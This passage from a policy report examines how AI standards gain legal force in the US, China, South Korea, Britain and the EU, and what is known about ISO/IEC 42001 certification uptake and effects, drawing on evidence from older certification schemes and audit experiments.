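SB 53 can also give force to federal documents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer that chooses to follow it satisfies the state's reporting duty.

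The federal government has relied on talks and requests, such as the White House task force's deadlines for safety teams and outside evaluators. These requests can influence what companies do before a release, especially companies that sell to the government, but they aren't law. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a developer that publicly promised to meet them and didn't, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers.

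An older law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be impractical or unlawful. An agency that bought the triage software could therefore oblige the seller by contract to meet an ISO/IEC standard, even though no statute on AI requires it.

### China's mandatory and recommended standards

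For AI, the practical difference between China's mandatory GB standards and its recommended GB/T ones is smaller than the country's Standardization Law suggests.

The Chinese standard GB 45438-2025, which took effect in September 2025, is mandatory. It supports a regulation on labelling AI-generated content from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. Services must add noticeable labels to the content and further information to the file's metadata. The height of the letters in an image's label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, so an image of 1,000 by 2,000 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high.

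China's GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, is only recommended. But a 2023 regulation requires public services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, who have used TC260's requirements to judge applications. A company that ignored the standard wouldn't break the Standardization Law, but it might not get permission to launch its chatbot.

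The standard developed from TC260's 2024 technical document, which sets pass marks of a kind that most Western documents leave out. When people check a random sample of 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, so in a sample of 300 it may answer no more than 15. It must also refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, which stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything.

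The precise numbers rest on judgements that aren't neutral. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination and breaches of people's rights. The committee's method could work in a country with different values, but the test measures only how well a chatbot stays within the limits the Chinese government has chosen.

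### South Korea, Britain and trade law

South Korea encourages outside checks through public purchasing. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires public bodies that buy "high-impact" AI to give priority to products that have gone through verification or certification. Sellers to private customers have no such incentive, so this works best where the state is a large buyer, such as in health care.

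Britain kept the European mechanism when it left the EU. Ministers can "designate" a standard, and a product that meets it is then presumed to comply with British law. But Britain has no general AI law for such standards to support. The maker of the triage software could use designated standards under the rules on medical devices, while the CV company would have no equivalent route.

International trade law gives ISO and IEC documents some weight in all these places. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. A regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily if another country complains that it does.

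This helps to explain why governments care about what SC 42 publishes, and why the EU had to be able to justify writing EN 18286. The Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 has different objectives and a different concept of risk would fit the agreement's exception. A country that rejected the international standard merely to favour its own companies would have a weaker justification.

### Who makes the value judgements

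The AI Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" and its accuracy to be "appropriate", but defines neither in numbers. Critics argue that legislators have handed political decisions to private bodies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Legislators took this approach from product safety law, where committees have long settled questions such as how strong a guard on a machine must be. But engineering knowledge can't determine how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

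The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", but said that many more organisations with expertise in rights were taking part than in other product safety work. These organisations include Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

A case about cigarettes shows how a technical choice can involve a value judgement. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, and refers to ISO methods for measuring them. Manufacturers make tiny holes in the filters, which let in air when a machine tests the cigarette. Smokers cover some of these holes with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine measures. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation and other groups challenged the use of these methods. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the EU Court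 of Justice upheld the law's reference to the ISO standards, but held that unpublished standards could not bind the general public. The choice of measuring method affected how much smoke people could inhale, and the choice of fairness measure could similarly affect hiring.

Defenders of the system reply that the law sets the goals and public institutions keep control. Providers may comply by other methods. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission handles the AI standards. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *James Elliott Construction* that it can interpret harmonised standards. The presumption of conformity can be rebutted, and under Article 82 an authority can act against a system that endangers people's health, safety or rights even if the system complies with the Act.

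These controls work well against a standard that contradicts the law. If a draft allowed providers to skip human oversight, the Commission could compare it with Article 14 and refuse to cite it. The controls work less well where the law sets no specific requirement. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, for example, so the Commission has no legal limit against which to check a tolerance of five or twenty percentage points. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements.

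Practical pressures weaken the controls further. Refusing a standard in autumn 2027 would leave providers without one just before their duties begin. A formal objection is possible only after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission then decides whether the objection succeeds. Courts are slower. An Irish court ruled on the swelling stone in 2011, but the EU Court of Justice did not answer the questions about the standard until 2016.

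The critics' description also needs correcting, because the committee has declined to make many of the value judgements that Parliament left to it. Its drafts on risk management and bias both leave the limits to the provider, a company that the Act regulates. Adding more civil society experts to the committee would improve the wording, but it wouldn't give the public a say in decisions that each provider makes later and mostly keeps in its own files.

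Public authorities can make such choices themselves, as American agencies did with the four-fifths rule in 1978 and China's regulators do for chatbots. EU legislators could set limits for particular uses, such as hiring, without fixing one number for every AI system. The AI Act already gives the Commission a more limited option. It can adopt a common specification, and one ground for doing so is that standards inadequately address fundamental rights. But it can do this only while no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely to soon. Citing a bias standard that lets providers choose the tolerance would therefore prevent the Commission from using this power.

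## How far developers have adopted the standards, and with what effect

Legal recognition gives companies a reason to use AI standards, but few have become certified. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has been available for almost three years, and estimates from 2026 put the number of certified organisations in the hundreds, including several of the largest AI developers.

### How many certificates there are

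Nobody publishes an official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so there is no reliable breakdown by country or sector. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards that GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists for the latest edition it covers.

The available estimates come from companies that sell related services. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certified organisations at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, gives about 350 by mid-2026 in *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), citing unnamed "industry compilations". Both companies have a reason to tell customers that they can still be among the first to get certified, so these figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

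| Standard | Subject | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 certificates (2024) |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 certificates (2024) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 certificates (2024) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI | Roughly 350 to 500 organisations (2026 estimates) |

On these figures there is one AI certificate for every 190 to 280 information security certificates. The older standards have had decades to spread, and their totals aren't exact either. The survey's count for ISO 9001 rose by 76% between 2023 and 2024, which must mostly reflect changes in who reported data.

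The number of certificates is also small compared with the number of companies using AI. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body, EVS, 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. The EU has roughly 1.5 million enterprises with ten or more employees, so about 300,000 of them use AI. Even if these enterprises held every certificate in the world, fewer than one in 600 would be certified. Many only use another company's chatbot, though, and have little reason to pay for an audit.

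A supplier's claim to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to check. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that none of the 9,278 records in the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, mentioned the standard nine months after BSI announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify against it. The international database IAF CertSearch doesn't let users list a certifier's certificates. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of this kind, advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for this standard, and the statement of applicability.

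### Which AI companies hold one

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have certificates, according to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA. Her list doesn't include Meta or xAI, but a buyer can't use the public database to establish that a company has no certificate. The scopes differ a good deal:

- OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer and business AI products and models, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.
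- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app (Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*).
- Anthropic lists the standard on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface.
- Microsoft started with 365 Copilot in March 2025 and now has eight certified products, including GitHub Copilot and a tool for radiologists, as CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* reports.
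- Salesforce names Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI.
- Huawei's covers five business areas, from telecoms equipment to car technology, according to its certifier, SGS (2026).

A certificate with a broad scope is not necessarily stronger, because auditors work from samples. Huawei's certificate doesn't mean that someone examined each of its products. Customers may also struggle to find out whether a certificate covers a particular product. For example, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which business products fall under three other audit programmes but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

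The audit results that companies announce tend to be perfect. Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit found no failings and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, also reported no failings when it gained its certificate (Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance*, 2026). Both companies may well be careful, but companies have little reason to announce audits that found problems.

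Anthropic's certificate shows how little certification can reveal about severe risks. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate in January 2025 as independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing risks. A customer who saw only the certificate would not have learned about the weaknesses that METR found 21 months later in the company's argument about misaligned models.

### Awareness, alignment and certification

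Surveys give much higher figures than certificate counts because they use looser measures. They may include companies that know of a standard but don't use it, or that call themselves "aligned" with it based on their own reading, whereas only certification requires an outsider to check.

In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, roughly a third of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and a similar share named NIST's framework. About 60% named the EU's data protection law. Influence is a low bar, since a manager who borrowed one heading from the standard could truthfully say yes. If a third of the EU's 300,000 AI-using enterprises were influenced by ISO/IEC 42001, that would be 100,000 companies, at least 200 times the estimated number of certified organisations worldwide. (The survey's respondents were probably larger and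 more interested in the subject than the average enterprise, so the true share is likely to be lower.)

*Trust in AI* (2025) draws on BSI's poll of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, run in February 2025 and repeated in August. The share who said their organisation used voluntary codes of practice rose from 19% to 34%, but only 24% reported having an AI governance programme. "Voluntary codes" could mean NIST's framework, an industry pledge or an in-house document, so the poll doesn't measure how many follow any particular standard. The answers also describe what leaders believe their companies do, and BSI itself sells certification.

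An older British scheme, Cyber Essentials, shows how far awareness and use can differ. It certifies that an organisation has basic protections against cyberattacks. In the UK government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, ten years after the scheme's launch, about 12% of businesses had heard of it and about 3% said they followed it.

A claim to be "aligned with" a standard can also conceal gaps when a company relies on a published comparison between two documents. NIST has a table that links its framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy counted 281 references to the standard in it, of which 202 point to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to the main clauses and none to the 38 controls in Annex A. The guidance follows the same numbering as the controls, so it is usually easy to find the matching control. But the table refers to the final draft of the standard, not the published edition,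 so a company that used it to claim alignment would still have to check the current text.

No comparable figures exist for IEEE's documents on ethics, transparency and bias. Companies can use the documents without telling anyone, and IEEE can count downloads more easily than products whose design changed as a result.

### Why companies adopt them

Companies most often cite customers as their reason for getting certified. Airship (2026), which sells marketing software, announced its certificate in October as a way for enterprises to "streamline procurement". A buyer that accepts the certificate may skip some of its own questions about how a supplier manages AI. Large buyers can make certification a condition. Microsoft's supplier programme, for example, asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI has sensitive uses.

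Consultancies have another motive for adopting the standards. KPMG Canada (2026) said that getting certified had given it experience to share with clients facing the same questions. This is a legitimate reason to learn a standard, but it means some early adopters also earn money when others follow them, and much of the published enthusiasm comes from such firms.

Public procurement could matter more in future. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, published guidelines in 2025 on how public authorities should word requests for accredited certificates in tenders, with a section on AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The guidelines don't oblige authorities to request certificates. South Korea's law goes further by giving checked products priority in some public purchases.

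Insurers are only beginning to influence adoption. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which gives companies a reason to look for separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance. The insurer pays when the standard's requirements fail, so it has a financial interest in whether they work. Insurers have published little evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lowers premiums.

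Some companies have also bought certificates because they expected a legal benefit. ISMS.online still presents ISO/IEC 42001 as "the leading candidate" for a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, although the European Commission has ruled it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certified company will have done much of the work without gaining the legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

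Some motives for adopting standards are internal. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave his company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. A young company may well benefit more than an established one, which probably has some of that structure already.

### What holds them back

For a small company, the main cost is usually staff time to build and run the management system, and the auditor's fee is extra. The best-known European figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, written by Renda and colleagues for the European Commission in 2021. It estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For the 60-employee company that sells the CV-ranking tool, the initial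 cost would be €3,200 to €5,500 per employee.

These figures are for the quality system that the AI Act requires, not ISO/IEC 42001, and predate both the final Act and the software that now automates some of the paperwork. They are also based on a company that has no existing system to build on. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics firm, began by matching the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to systems it already ran for information security, quality and other subjects. Dynascale had a combined audit for AI and information security. The tens of thousands of companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are therefore the most likely to adopt the AI standard next.

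Overlap between the standards adds to the cost. Bologa expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, which customers abroad recognise, and the European standards, which have legal effect. She notes that large companies can absorb the duplication, but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A small European provider with a limited budget and a high-risk product has good reason to start with EN 18286, because the law requires that work whether or not customers ask for a certificate.

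Most of the other European standards are still drafts, so waiting can be sensible too. In the survey described in the *AI Index Report 2026*, more organisations blamed gaps in knowledge than limited budgets for their slow progress on responsible AI.

### Less uptake for explainability and fairness

As far as anyone can measure, management and security standards have spread further than documents on explainability and bias. Companies can advertise a certificate for management or security. TS 6254 (on explainability) and TS 12791 (on bias) have no established certification scheme, so a developer that follows either has little to show customers.

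IEEE offers certification for transparency and algorithmic bias through its CertifAIEd programme, and the City of Vienna was an early recipient. But none of the large AI developers promotes this mark the way it promotes ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Publishing fairness results is also riskier for a company than announcing a management certificate, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the results against it.

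Even a legal requirement has led few employers in New York City to publish such results. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18, or less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law lets employers decide whether their tool falls within its definition, so some of the others may have been exempt, and outsiders can't tell which. Employers have even less reason to publish results under a voluntary standard.

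Certified developers also differ widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. In December 2025 IBM scored 95, while Anthropic and Google scored below 50, though all three had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard requires little public disclosure, so a company can comply with it and still score low. Buyers therefore can't judge a developer's transparency from the certificate alone.

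### What studies of AI certification have found

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI standards reduce harm. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Evidence on effects has had even less time to accumulate.

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies that report benefits from adopting the standard, one in logistics (Mazzinghy and colleagues, 2025) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar and colleagues, 2024). The reported gains were in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Reputation and trust can improve because a company has a certificate, even if its AI makes as many mistakes as before. The 2024 study appeared within about a year of the standard, which is too soon to observe lasting effects. The TVS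 case is more concrete, since the firm monitors its AI assistant and regularly interviews the people who use it. But a single case can't show whether the standard led to these practices or the managers would have adopted them anyway.

A convincing study would compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones, but there may not yet be enough certified companies. If 10% of uncertified companies had a serious AI incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test. The certified group would then have to include roughly every certified organisation in the 2026 estimates. If the rates were 2% and 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group. Certified companies might also find and report more of their incidents, which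 would make them look worse.

### What older certificates changed

Researchers have had much longer to study certification for quality, environmental management and information security than for AI. Their findings on its effects are mixed, and are more favourable for business performance than for outcomes that affect other people.

| Study | Standard and sample | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
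| Levine and Toffel (2010) | ISO 9001; nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a matched sample | Better survival, and faster growth in sales and jobs; injury rates fell slightly, total injury costs did not | Companies chose whether to certify |
| Potoski and Prakash (2005) | ISO 14001; about 3,700 US facilities | Better compliance with air pollution law | Companies chose whether to certify |
| Boiral (2007) | ISO 14001; nine certified organisations in Canada | Often a ceremonial system with limited effect on daily work | Few cases, studied through interviews |
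| Podrecca and colleagues (2022) | ISO/IEC 27001; 143 US-listed companies | Better profitability and sales | Did not measure security breaches |

Levine and Toffel's study is the most useful comparison for AI safety because it covers harm to workers as well as business results. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 grew faster than matched companies that didn't, but the reduction in injuries was small. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider harm to people, which is a reason to hope it will reduce harm more.

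Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A company with ambitious managers may seek a certificate and also improve for other reasons. Potoski and Prakash used statistical methods to allow for this, and their result suggests that a management standard can improve behaviour alongside a law. But they studied facilities that government inspectors could already visit. Most providers of high-risk AI will check their own systems, so the environmental result may not carry over.

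Boiral's interviews at nine organisations show how a company can get certified without changing much. Staff prepared documents for the auditors, sometimes shortly before a visit, while ordinary work continued as before. The sample is too small to establish how common this is. Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested the same idea at US facilities certified to ISO 14001 by measuring how thoroughly each had put the standard into practice. Facilities that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

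The CV company could use its impact assessment to change which applicants its tool may reject, or it could have a consultant write the assessment the week before the audit. An auditor might notice the second approach, for example by asking engineers when they last used the document. Certifiers are careful not to promise too much. EY CertifyPoint states in its certificate for Google Cloud's quality management system that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

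Results are more encouraging in cybersecurity, where the UK government has reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that signs up, but it is large and concerns actual losses. Cyber Essentials prescribes specific technical measures, such as installing security updates within 14 days, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its controls. Specific requirements may therefore be more effective, though nobody has compared the two approaches for AI.

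### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the strongest evidence on what makes audits work. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned 473 plants to either this arrangement or a new one. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked.

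Auditors working under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Plants were randomly assigned to the old or new rules, so differences between the companies can't explain the result.

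A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate likewise chooses and pays its certifier. Unlike in Gujarat, however, accreditation bodies observe some audits, and certifiers may not advise the companies they certify, which removes one conflict of interest. A management audit also produces no single measurement that someone could repeat. But an accreditation body could still borrow part of the Gujarat design by sending a second team to repeat a random sample of audits and publishing how often the two teams disagreed.
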